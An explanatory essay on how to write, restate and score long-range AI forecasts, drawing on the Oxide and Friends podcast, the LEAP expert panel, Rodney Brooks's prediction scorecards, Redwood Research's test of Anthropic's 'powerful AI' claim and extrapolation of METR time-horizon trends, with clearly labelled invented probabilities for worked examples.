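# Six-year forecasts about AI: how to make them, restate them each year and score them

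## What a six-year AI forecast is and who makes them

A six-year AI forecast predicts what AI systems, or the industry that sells them, will be like in six years. It may concern what a system can do, such as build a web browser, or a quantity outside AI, such as the number of students taking computer science degrees. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have changed so quickly that even some forecasters call the exercise absurd. A few forecasters publish predictions anyway, then restate them each year and check how accurate the earlier ones were.

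One of the longest-running examples is Oxide and Friends, a podcast from the server maker Oxide Computer. Bryan Cantrill, one of the company's founders, hosts it with the engineer Adam Leventhal. Each January they and their guests predict what will happen in one, three and six years, and review earlier predictions.

### The January predictions

The practice predates the podcast. Cantrill (2015), in *Predicteria 2015*, recalled that he and fellow kernel developers at Sun Microsystems met early each year from 2000 to 2008 to make predictions over the same three time spans. The first six-year predictions therefore date from 2000 and came due in 2006. ScyllaDB's *Bryan Cantrill on What's Next for Infrastructure, Open Source, Rust* quotes one of them: "Most CPUs have four or more cores."

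Cantrill and Leventhal revived the ritual on 3 January 2022, and the table in Oxide and Friends' *Predictions 2022* (2022) has a column for each time horizon. The hosts have added new predictions every January since, but the podcast's first six-year predictions don't come due until January 2028. AI was a side topic that first year. Ben Stoltz, a participant, predicted that the best AIs would have emotional problems and that AI specialists would be more therapists than programmers. A compiler specialist sent in a late entry predicting that machines would program themselves from a formal description, and added that this was really a ten-year prediction.

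By January 2025 AI dominated the show. On Oxide and Friends (2025), Leventhal predicted that by 2031 most AI computing would have moved off graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which Nvidia built its business. The programmer Steve Klabnik expected another technology to have replaced AI as the one that gets almost unlimited funding. Cantrill said that computer science degrees would fall below 70,000 a year, about their level in 2015. The new guest was Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog about language models. He wrote in *My AI/LLM predictions for the next 1, 3 and 6 years* (2025) that he had never before been brave enough to make predictions in public. He offered two rival pictures of 2031, one in which artists use generative tools to make great work and one in which AI that can do almost any human job causes economic misery and mass unrest.

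The hosts recorded the next batch on 5 January 2026, so its six-year predictions come due in January 2032. In the written list from that session, Oxide and Friends' *Predictions 2026!!* (2026), Leventhal predicts that Jensen Huang will hand over the running of Nvidia, and Klabnik predicts that AI will not cause the total collapse of economies and governments. Cantrill predicts that Nvidia's shares will not be above their November 2025 peak. He also expects the DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, to list language models among the things that can induce psychosis.

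Willison's six-year prediction that day was that being paid just to type code would disappear as a job, as punching cards did. He argued in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026) that AI tools are automating the step from a detailed specification to lines of code, and said the share of his own code that he wrote by hand had already dropped to a single-digit percentage. People will still have to work out what to build and whether it works, so he expects software engineering to stay "an enormous career".

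Even so, Willison's prediction exists in two versions. He said on the show that he did not think anyone would have that job in six years, but the written list says the number of people who have it drops "to almost nothing". If a few thousand people still had the job, the spoken version would be wrong and the written one would still hold. Cantrill's Nvidia prediction also differs between versions. The written list gives the share ticker, whereas on Oxide and Friends he spoke of the company's peak valuation. Share price and valuation can move differently if the company issues shares or buys them back.

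Nobody on the show claims to be forecasting carefully. When Michael Cafarella, an MIT researcher, asked on Oxide and Friends (2024) whether the aim was accuracy or entertainment, Cantrill answered that the two were opposed and that accurate predictions are not very interesting. Leventhal explained that someone who predicts enslavement by an AI overlord will look like a genius if it happens, but nobody gets credit for correctly predicting that people will go on keeping dogs. Predictions chosen this way will lean towards the unlikely, so the speaker may not have thought each one more likely than not to come true.

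Still, one great merit of the practice is that the hosts keep the recordings and can play back the arguments around their predictions. At Sun they wrote down the predictions but not the arguments, and Cantrill complained on Oxide and Friends that whenever someone turned out to be right, the others would insist that everyone had known it at the time.

### Three other regular forecasters

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the most systematic of the regular efforts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, launched it in June 2025 and plans to survey the same people roughly monthly for three years. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about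 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it reweights to match the US population. Each survey has a theme, and panellists explain their numerical forecasts in writing. The organisers use open-ended answers from one survey to write questions for the next. In a typical question, panellists forecast the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The median answer was 18% among experts and 10% among the public, compared with an actual share of about 4% in late 2024.

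The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its members forecast when AI will reach certain milestones. They usually give a median arrival date, the date by which they think a milestone is 50% likely to have been reached. They have since changed those dates.

Rodney Brooks published a long list of technology predictions with dates attached in January 2018 and has graded them publicly every January since. Brooks is a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum.

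### Horizon, resolution, probability and calibration

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. Willison's prediction, made in January 2026 about January 2032, had a horizon of six years. If he repeats it in January 2029, the horizon will be three years.

*Resolution* is the ruling, under criteria fixed in advance, on whether a predicted event happened or what value a quantity took. Cantrill's prediction about degrees can be resolved almost automatically by looking up the annual count, since 68,000 means yes and 72,000 means no. Most predictions on the podcast are harder to resolve. In 2024 Cantrill predicted that recording every meeting and having language models process the recordings would transform middle management. When Leventhal asked how anyone would judge that, Cantrill improvised a test, which was that the new style of management would have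 a name, and maybe a book.

Without such a test, people can grade the same prediction in opposite ways. In January 2025, Willison predicted that AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, would flop that year, except for coding and research assistants. On the morning of the next session, he judged in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT* (Willison, 2026) that he "did very badly" on his 2025 predictions. That afternoon, Cantrill told him he had "absolutely nailed" the one about agents. Willison half agreed, saying that 2025 had been the year of agents after all but that his exception was exactly right.

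A *probability forecast* gives the chance of an event as a number. Willison's prediction that nobody will be paid just to type code by January 2032 would be one if he had attached a probability, such as 60%. A percentage can also be a forecast of a vote share. For one LEAP question, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what share of the panel will say, in December 2030, that each description fits best. Their average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. An expert could be almost certain that 23% of colleagues will pick that scenario, just as a pollster can expect a candidate to take 55% of the vote and put the chance of victory at 90%. The institute at first reported these shares as probabilities, and corrected its wording after readers objected.

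*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of ten events looks well calibrated if seven happen and overconfident if only four do. Ten events are too few to settle it, though, and a single 70% event that fails to happen tells you very little. The podcast's published lists don't include probabilities, so nobody can measure the calibration of the people on them.

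### Two meanings of "restating"

A forecaster who returns to Willison's prediction in January 2027 can ask again about January 2032, which is then five years away. This is *fixed-target restatement*, in which the event and the date stay the same and the horizon shrinks each year until it reaches zero. The forecaster can instead ask about January 2033, which is again six years ahead. This is a *rolling-horizon forecast*, in which the date moves one year later each year.

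The two can produce very different numbers from the same opinion. For example, Leventhal predicts that Huang will hand over Nvidia. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of this in any given year. The figure is invented, and a constant chance is unrealistic for a man in his sixties, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The chance that Huang leaves within *h* years is then 1 − 0.9^*h*, or 47% for six years. Suppose also that Huang stays and the forecaster keeps the 10% estimate.

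| Forecast made in January | Years left to January 2032 | Fixed target: gone by January 2032 | Rolling target date | Rolling: gone within six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 47% | January 2032 | 47% |
| 2027 | 5 | 41% | January 2033 | 47% |
| 2028 | 4 | 34% | January 2034 | 47% |
| 2029 | 3 | 27% | January 2035 | 47% |
| 2030 | 2 | 19% | January 2036 | 47% |
| 2031 | 1 | 10% | January 2037 | 47% |
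| 2032 | 0 | resolves no | January 2038 | 47% |

The forecaster's opinion is the same in both columns, and the fixed-target number falls only because less time remains before the target date. A reader who saw only the fixed-target column might conclude that the forecaster had lost faith in the prediction, while one who saw only the rolling column might conclude that the forecaster had learned nothing from six uneventful years.

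A fixed-target forecast is more useful than a rolling one for checking a forecaster. All its numbers concern one event, so a change from one year to the next is a revision, and they can all be scored against the same outcome in 2032. A rolling forecast is better for planning because it always covers the next six years, but each edition is a new forecast that has to be resolved separately. It also lets a forecaster keep predicting that an event is near, however often it fails to happen. Willison admits that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing attack that hijacks an AI system through text planted in its input, and that each time it doesn't happen.

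The podcast mostly makes rolling forecasts, with a new list and a new target date each January. When its regulars do return to an old prediction, they tend to change the event as well. In January 2024 Cantrill predicted that generative AI would revolutionise schooling up to the eighth grade by 2030. A year later he said he would "restate" and tweak this, but the new version was about grades nine to twelve, by 2031. Willison kept his date but predicted something harder. On 5 January 2026 he had predicted that within three years somebody would build a web browser mainly with AI, and that it would surprise no one. Then a programmer working with a single coding agent produced a basic but working browser in three days. On 27 January Willison wrote in *predictions* (2026), the section of his blog that collects such posts, that he was upgrading the forecast for 2029 to a *production-grade* browser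 built by a small team. Both men's predictions had become more ambitious, or at least more specific, but neither change can be read as a revision, because comparing the probabilities of two different events doesn't show how a forecaster's view of either has changed.

### Why six years is awkward

People who make these forecasts say that six years is uncomfortably far ahead. Before his first appearance, Willison (2025) wrote in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2025* that he found even six months hard to imagine for language models and that six years would be "absolute science fiction". In January 2026 Cantrill said he had struggled to come up with longer-range predictions because whatever he thought of seemed likely to happen within a year. He therefore chose things that change slowly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the psychiatric manual, which takes years to revise, and the number of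 degrees awarded, which trails students' choices by about four years.

The products and measures named in a six-year forecast may not last six years. In January 2023 the podcast regular Ian Grunert predicted that Apple would enter and leave the virtual-reality business within six years. Apple announced a headset that June, and by January 2025 Klabnik said on the show that production of the current model was ending. A forecast that relied on that headset's 2029 sales as a measure would already have been in doubt. Terms can also fall out of use or change meaning. "Web3", a label for internet services built on blockchains, so dominated the 2022 session that the hosts limited everyone to one prediction about it. Leventhal correctly predicted that people would stop using the term within a year. "AGI", artificial general intelligence, is still in use, but its meaning keeps changing. Willison pointed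 to press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI had defined it as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit.

Forecasters can also misremember how many years a forecast covers. In January 2026, Willison recalled making a three-year prediction that a film made partly with generative AI would win an Oscar. Leventhal reminded him that the prediction, made twelve months earlier, was for six years.

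The other difficulty is that feedback comes late. Someone who writes a batch of six-year forecasts every January, starting in 2026, will have written six batches before the first one resolves in 2032, and may have repeated the same mistake in all of them. By January 2036 that person will have written eleven batches and seen the results of five. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and can correct a bad habit within weeks.

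## Writing predictions that can still be judged in six years

Whoever rules on a six-year prediction may have no memory of what the forecaster meant. Cantrill's prediction that computer science degrees will fall below 70,000 a year looks safe from argument, yet it leaves gaps. When it comes due in January 2031, the latest official count will probably cover students who graduated in 2029. Universities also award degrees in data science and information systems, which may or may not count. A forecaster can close most gaps of this kind by writing down, in order:

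1. the event, with a definition of every word that could stretch;
2. the threshold, a number that separates yes from no;
3. the data source, down to the table and the version;
4. the date of the event, and the date by which the data must be out;
5. the person who rules, preferably someone other than the forecaster;
6. the fallback if the source stops publishing or changes its method.

### Three questions from one prediction

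Willison's prediction about typing code has an event and a rough date but nothing else on the list. Here are three ways to complete it, all for January 2032.

- **A survey.** Do fewer than 5% of people who write software for a living in the United States say that their main job is to type code from instructions that other people have worked out?
- **An occupation statistic.** Has the number of "computer programmers" in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly count fallen below 10% of its May 2025 level? The bureau uses this title for people who write code to other people's specifications, and counts software developers separately.
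- **A panel.** Do most members of a panel of five software engineers agree that nobody in the country still earns a living just by typing code?

Suppose that by 2032 AI tools write nearly all new code. A few banks and defence contractors ban the tools, and 3% of survey respondents still type code to order at these firms. Many companies have kept the title "computer programmer" for staff who check what the AI writes, so the official count has fallen only to 40% of its 2025 level. The survey question resolves yes, but the statistic resolves no. The panel also says no because it has heard about the defence contractors. It would have said yes to the version in the podcast's written list, which reads "almost nobody".

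A prediction can also come true as worded when the change it was meant to forecast hasn't happened. The US government plans to revise its list of occupations in 2028. Suppose it merges programmers into software developers while a fifth of the people in the survey still type code to other people's specifications. The official count of programmers would drop to zero, and a judge who follows the wording literally would have to rule that the prediction came true.

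| Invented world in January 2032 | Survey | Occupation statistic | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all code, but the job title survives | Yes (3%) | No (40% of 2025 level) | No |
| A fifth still type code to order, but the category disappears | No (20%) | Yes (count is zero) | No |

The survey is the best of the three. It asks people about their work rather than their job title, and it produces a number every year that a forecaster can watch. The panel's answer depends on a single word and on whom its members happen to know. The running example from here on, called *the typing question*, is therefore:

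> In January 2032, will fewer than 5% of people who write software for a living in the United States say their main job is typing code by hand from instructions other people have worked out?

A polling firm asks at least 1,000 such people the question every January from 2027, always in the same words. Someone other than the forecaster judges the prediction by 31 March 2032, using the firm's published percentage. If the firm drops out, another can take over with the same wording. If nobody runs the survey that winter, a five-person panel judges the prediction against the same 5% threshold.

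A 1% threshold for "almost nothing" may be too low, because the few people in any survey who misread the question or tick the wrong box could by themselves keep the figure above it. Because of sampling error, a survey of 1,000 respondents will usually give a figure between 3.6% and 6.4% when the true share is exactly 5%, so a close result will be partly luck. The rule about using the published percentage at least prevents an argument over a close result.

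The question has other weaknesses. Somebody has to pay for the survey. A US survey will count the job as gone if companies have merely moved it abroad, which isn't what Willison meant. Nobody knows the starting figure. If the first survey finds that the share is already 4%, the forecaster should say so and write a harder question.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to keep reviewing them until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Brooks (2018) gave most of them a "no earlier than" (NET) year. Some have a "by" year, either alone or as the end of a window. He marked a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

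Brooks grades his predictions by colour. Green means accurate, red means too pessimistic and blue means too optimistic (Brooks, 2021, *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*). In January 2023 he counted 14 greens and one red, and the first blue had just appeared (Brooks, 2023, *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*).

A prediction with a "no earlier than" (NET) date can turn green easily. NET 2024 turns green if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2023, even if it never happens. Only one prediction in the self-driving table, about a city banning human drivers from a large area, has a "by" date. The rest can fail only if the technology arrives early. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that special motorway lanes for driverless cars and garages where cars park themselves wouldn't come soon, since nobody had been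 working on either. He marks predictions pale blue if they turned green but still look too optimistic years later, as he did with the one about lanes.

#### Flying cars and driverless taxis

Brooks predicted that no US resident would be able to buy a flying car before 2036, and in 2018 he defined the term. The vehicle had to be able to go anywhere a car can, and to carry someone in office clothes, with a few hours' training and no pilot's licence, on a 100-mile trip made largely by air. Since then, companies and journalists have come to use "flying car" for small electric helicopters that can't drive at all. In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* announced that flying cars were here, but its reporter had needed seven days of training, and a flight suit to protect his clothes from vomit, to fly a one-seater over farmland or water. A judge who went by headlines would have marked Brooks wrong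 by more than ten years, whereas a judge using his definition can quickly rule the machine out.

Brooks was less careful in defining "driverless". In the 2018 post, he didn't say whether a taxi counts if a person in a control room can help it out of trouble. He settled that in a note dated 1 January 2019, ruling out any human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". He therefore did not count the service that Waymo, Google's sister company, opened to the public in a suburb of Phoenix in 2020.

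Brooks didn't always keep to the rule. In 2022 he took three rides in San Francisco with Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, and in his next scorecard he called it a "truly driverless taxi service". Cruise later admitted that its staff intervened a few per cent of the time, and in January 2024 Brooks wrote in capitals that this was not driverless.

By the end of 2024, one of Brooks's predictions had become harder to judge. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked before 2032. Brooks (2025) conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He created a new grade, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to fulfil a prediction but still depend on people behind the scenes.

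In July 2026, Brooks (2026) loosened his definition of driverless in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, agreeing to count taxi services with remote operators, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Even with the looser definition, he called the prediction correct 18 months early, because Waymo had been in five cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, and he couldn't see it growing fivefold in 2027. Waymo has since grown faster than he expected. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it had reached 14 cities by 2 September. It would still have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027 for his prediction to fail.

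In the same post, he judged six other predictions before their deadlines. Some were hardly in doubt. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He also admitted that he had been too optimistic in expecting tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026.

#### Do his claims of accuracy survive?

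Brooks (2026) said in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though they were a little too optimistic overall. Whether his predictions about driverless taxis held up depends on how a judge defines "driverless".

| Prediction about driverless taxis | If remote help disqualifies a service | If remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First limited service in a major city, NET 2022 | Right | Doubtful: Waymo opened near Phoenix in 2020 |
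| Ten major cities, NET 2025 | Right | Right: Waymo was in three |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities, NET 2028 | Very likely right | Likely right: 14 cities in September 2026 |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere in one city, NET 2032 | Not yet broken | Wrong by about eight years |

Either column is a respectable record for predictions that many people thought gloomy in 2018. But Brooks uses both definitions in his July 2026 post. He counts Waymo towards the 50 cities despite its remote operators, which doesn't hurt his score. Yet he cites the same operators when he claims he was accurate on predictions that companies seem to have beaten.

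Brooks's defence has some merit. He made his predictions in reply to companies that were promising cars with no human help, and he wrote down his objection to remote operators before any such service had opened to the public. Remote help also matters in practice, because the case for robotaxis rests on not paying people to drive them. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation that staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks could also point out that his 2018 milestones were for "viable sustainable businesses", which would rule out a service that loses money. He seldom uses that argument now, and only his prediction about parking garages includes the word "profitable".

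A strict judge would most dispute the green that Brooks gave his prediction about AI's "next big thing". He had predicted that something "beyond deep learning" would win general acceptance between 2023 and 2027. In January 2022 he reviewed the candidates, including the transformer networks behind language models, and judged them all to be offshoots of deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else emerged, he would probably have to give himself a bad grade. Two years later he named language models as the next big thing and marked the prediction correct. In his favour, he had told a reader in 2018 that he expected the hype to move to a new "poster child" while deep learning stayed in use. Language models fit that description, but he gave it only in a reply in the comments, and the prediction in the table is still worded "beyond deep learning".

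The original post and the 2021 scorecard give NET 2022 for the first taxi service, but the tables from January 2022 onwards give NET 2021, although Brooks says he has never altered the date column. The change is probably a copying slip and doesn't affect the grade, but it shows why a forecaster should keep an untouched copy of the original.

Brooks dropped the long tables in July 2026 because few dated predictions were left and much of the technology had gone in directions that nobody expected. He will mention each remaining prediction when its date comes up. He will also follow five new ones from *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (Brooks, 2025), which run to January 2036 and will be much harder to grade. For example, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, but he doesn't say how to measure it. He also expects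 companies to keep using the name "humanoid robot" for machines with wheels and three arms, but he doesn't define the term to guard against that change of meaning.

### Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI"

A judge can sometimes repair a vague prediction before it comes due. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic sent the White House recommendations on AI policy. Its blog post about them said that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out that autumn to make this testable. The result was Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

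Nobody can easily check whether a machine is as clever as a Nobel laureate, so Greenblatt asked what work such a machine could take over. He drew three tests from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei:

- AI can do virtually all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people would.
- In most scientific fields, AI can do virtually all the research work at any given company that people could do remotely.
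- AI can do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The tests concern what AI is able to do, so AI could pass them even if there isn't enough computing power to automate every such job at once, or if companies are slow to try. Greenblatt read "early 2027" generously, as the first half of the year, and proposed to call the prediction false if AI obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. This rule doesn't cover the case where AI passes one test and fails the others, but he treats automated AI research as the minimum, which would settle most such cases.

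Greenblatt also had to work out how confident Anthropic was, because its documents differ on this. The blog post says "we expect". The submission says such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Amodei's essay, which the blog post cites, says powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Greenblatt settled on about 50% as Anthropic's probability for early 2027 and put his own at about 6%.

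The difference between "expect" and "could" affects how much a missed forecast should lower a reader's confidence in the forecaster's view. Suppose a reader thinks Anthropic's view and Greenblatt's are equally credible, and powerful AI then fails to arrive. Greenblatt's view gave that outcome a 94% chance. If Anthropic meant that powerful AI had a 50% chance of arriving, the reader's confidence in its view should fall from 50% to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.94), or about 35%. If "could" meant 25%, it should fall only to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.94), or about 44%. If powerful AI did arrive, confidence in Anthropic's view should rise to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.06), or about 89%, if it had stated 50%, compared with about 81% if it had stated 25%. A company that doesn't state a probability can wait for the outcome and then say it meant whichever number makes its forecast look better.

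Greenblatt worked backwards to earlier milestones so that he could learn something before July 2027. He shortened the timeline in the scenario *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that it ended with powerful AI in March 2027. On that path, by June 2026 AI would make research engineers almost three times as productive and would usually succeed at tasks that take an employee two weeks. His own forecast was for a speed-up of about 1.75 times by the end of 2026, with AI managing tasks that take nearly a day. He said in advance that if June 2026 matched the fast path, he would raise his probability from 6% to perhaps 15%. The fast-path milestones are his own reconstruction, though, and Anthropic never agreed to them.

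### Measures that wear out or stay secret

Greenblatt relied partly on the *METR time horizon*, a measure from the independent evaluator METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The trend pointed to 16 hours at a 50% success rate by the end of 2026. But he warned that by then METR might have too few hard tasks for the number to mean much. Benchmarks scored out of 100% have a similar problem, since they can't register progress once models score close to 100%.

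Anyone writing a six-year question should assume that its benchmark will stop being useful before the six years are up. The writer can specify that the answer is yes if the benchmark's owner retires it because models have passed the threshold. The question should also name the benchmark's version, because the same model can score differently on a new set of tasks. If the owner publishes a new version, the judge could switch to it only if several older models have scores on both versions, so that scores can be converted. Otherwise the judge should keep using the old version for as long as anyone runs it.

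A measure can also stay available but have little to do with the event being forecast. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research objected that the share of lines is a poor measure of how much more work gets done. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20–40% when AI was probably writing most of the code they kept. For the same reason, the typing question is about people's main job rather than who or what wrote each line.

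Other numbers exist only inside companies. Brooks says the rate of human intervention will be the key metric for self-driving cars, but the companies don't advertise it. His own figures are second-hand, and put it at once every mile or two in one scorecard and once every few miles in the next. Greenblatt's speed-up for research engineers is just as hard for outsiders to check. A question about such a quantity needs either a public substitute, such as the number of remote staff that a regulator requires a company to report, or a judge with access to the private figure.

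AI companies may also keep their strongest systems to themselves. Anthropic's prediction doesn't require powerful AI to be on sale, so it could come true in a laboratory months before outsiders find out. A question about models that anyone can use is easier to judge, but the answer may become yes later. If unreleased models count too, the question needs to be judged some time after its deadline. For example, forecasters could ask whether a system existed by 1 July 2027, based on evidence that is public by 1 July 2028.

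### Several thresholds, and stated conditions

Several thresholds give more information than one. Brooks did well to predict driverless taxis in one city, then ten, then 50, because a reader can see that Waymo's 14 cities fall between his milestones of ten and 50. The typing question can have extra thresholds too. The probabilities here and all later ones for this question are invented.

| Share whose main job is typing code to order, January 2032 | Invented probability, January 2026 |
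|---|---|
| Below 20% | 75% |
| Below 10% | 55% |
| Below 5% (the typing question) | 40% |

If the survey comes in at 6%, the typing question resolves no, but the other two resolve yes and show that the forecaster had the direction right. The table also shows that the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the share lands between 10% and 20%, and a 25% chance that it stays at 20% or more. The probabilities cannot rise as the threshold gets stricter, so a forecaster who gave 60% to "below 5%" and 55% to "below 10%" would have made an obvious mistake.

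The forecaster should also say which surprises would cancel the forecast. Brooks allows no such exceptions. In January 2021 he ruled out Covid as an excuse for optimistic predictions for 2020, arguing that predictions run late precisely because forecasters underestimate the unexpected, and that Covid was one more example. His rule is fair to anyone who gave a date without conditions. A forecaster who wants an exception has to write it down beforehand, as the AI Futures Project now does with some of its forecasts.

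For AI, the obvious condition is that governments don't slow it down. This condition needs as careful a definition as the event being forecast. One version is that no US law or international agreement stops companies from training or selling more capable AI systems for six months or longer before January 2032. If one does, the conditional forecast is not scored.

A forecast that is void if there is a slowdown doesn't help someone deciding whether to train as a programmer, who needs to know what will happen either way. The forecaster can serve both purposes by giving three numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance of no slowdown, a 45% chance that the typing question resolves yes in that case, and a 20% chance that it does if there is a slowdown. The overall probability is 0.80 × 45% + 0.20 × 20% = 40%, which matches the table. The typing question itself has no conditions, so it will resolve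 yes or no whatever governments do.

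## Choosing the numbers for capabilities and adoption

The invented 40% for the typing question is a single probability for one month. It doesn't show whether the forecaster expects the job to vanish in 2028 or in 2031, or how far from 5% the share might end up. Anyone who plans to revise the forecast every year needs those details. A *distribution* includes them because it spreads the probability over all the possible dates or values.

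### Stating a distribution and checking it

For a question about when something will happen, the forecaster can give a probability for each year up to the target date. The table shows invented forecasts, all dated January 2026, of when the share of people typing code to order will first fall below 5% in the yearly survey.

| Survey in January | Chance it has happened by then | Chance it first happens in this survey | Chance it happens now, if it hasn't before |
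|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2028 | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| 2029 | 11% | 7% | 7% |
| 2030 | 21% | 10% | 11% |
| 2031 | 32% | 11% | 14% |
| 2032 | 42% | 10% | 15% |

The "by then" column can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2029 has also happened by 2030. The last column divides each year's new probability by the probability that the event hasn't happened yet (for 2032, 10% out of 68%), and it is the best place to look for mistakes. A jump in that column from 3% to 25% and back would need a reason, such as a law taking effect that year. The 42% at the bottom can't be lower than the 40% for the typing question, and it is a little higher because the share could dip below 5% in one survey and recover by January 2032.

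Forecasters usually answer a question about how large something will be by giving a few points of the distribution. A 10% point is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a one-in-ten chance of falling below. For the share in January 2032, the 10%, 50% and 90% points might be 1%, 8% and 35% (these numbers are invented). The points have to agree with the probabilities already given for the thresholds. If the forecaster has put 40% on "below 5%" and 55% on "below 10%", a median of 12% would contradict them, because the median has to be below 10%.

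Three points also show how lopsided a forecast is. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland's 10% point was June 2027, his median January 2030 and his 90% point October 2070. Daniel Kokotajlo's were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Their medians are only about two years apart, but Lifland thinks it could easily take decades, while Kokotajlo hardly allows for that.

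Readers can misread a forecast if they overlook a condition in the question. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It then asked for the year, assuming that this happens. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050. Someone who gave exactly those answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.80 × 50%, or 40%. Under the same assumption, the median expert gave a 75% chance of agreement by 2065, which makes the overall chance by then 0.80 × 75%, or 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s.

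A chart of the experts' medians also shows only how much they disagree, not how unsure each of them is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, calculated that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

### Extrapolating a capability trend

Most forecasts of AI capabilities start from a trend. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table starts from three hours and runs for six years, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

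| Doubling time | Doublings in six years | Growth | 80% METR time horizon in May 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 18 | 262,000-fold | 390 working years |
| 4.3 months | 16.8 | 111,000-fold | 170 working years |
| 6.5 months | 11.2 | 2,300-fold | 3.4 working years |
| 7 months | 10.3 | 1,250-fold | 1.9 working years |

All four rates have some support. Seven months was METR's original estimate. In January 2026, using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time of its 50% time horizon at 196.5 days (6.5 months) over the whole series and 130.8 days (4.3 months) counting only models since 2023. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimate that April as 4 months and Lifland's as 4.5 months. Over six years, a doubling time of 4.5 months gives 16 doublings instead of the 18 at 4 months, so the result is a quarter as large.

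The longer the forecast, the less an error in the starting value matters compared with an error in the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Over one year, a doubling time of four months gives 8-fold growth and one of seven months gives 3.3-fold growth. That is a 2.4-fold difference, about the same size as the possible error in the starting value. Over six years, the difference between the two doubling times grows to 210-fold, while the error in the starting value is still 2.3-fold. Six-year forecasters should therefore spend most of their effort on estimating the growth rate.

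#### What a horizon of 390 years can mean

Nobody could test an AI on a task that would take a programmer 390 years. The figure might represent a two-year project for 200 people, but that would also involve dividing up work and settling disputes, which METR's tasks don't measure. Once the figure exceeds the length of any job a company would give one person, we learn very little from further doublings.

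It is more useful to ask when the trend will cross a meaningful threshold. Getting from three hours to one working year takes 9.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, the trend reaches a working year in June 2029, and at seven months, in October 2031. The two forecasts differ 210-fold about 2032 but by only 28 months about this date, and even the slowest rate in the table reaches the threshold just before January 2032. A working year is more than enough for the typing question, since few people receive a specification that takes a year to type up.

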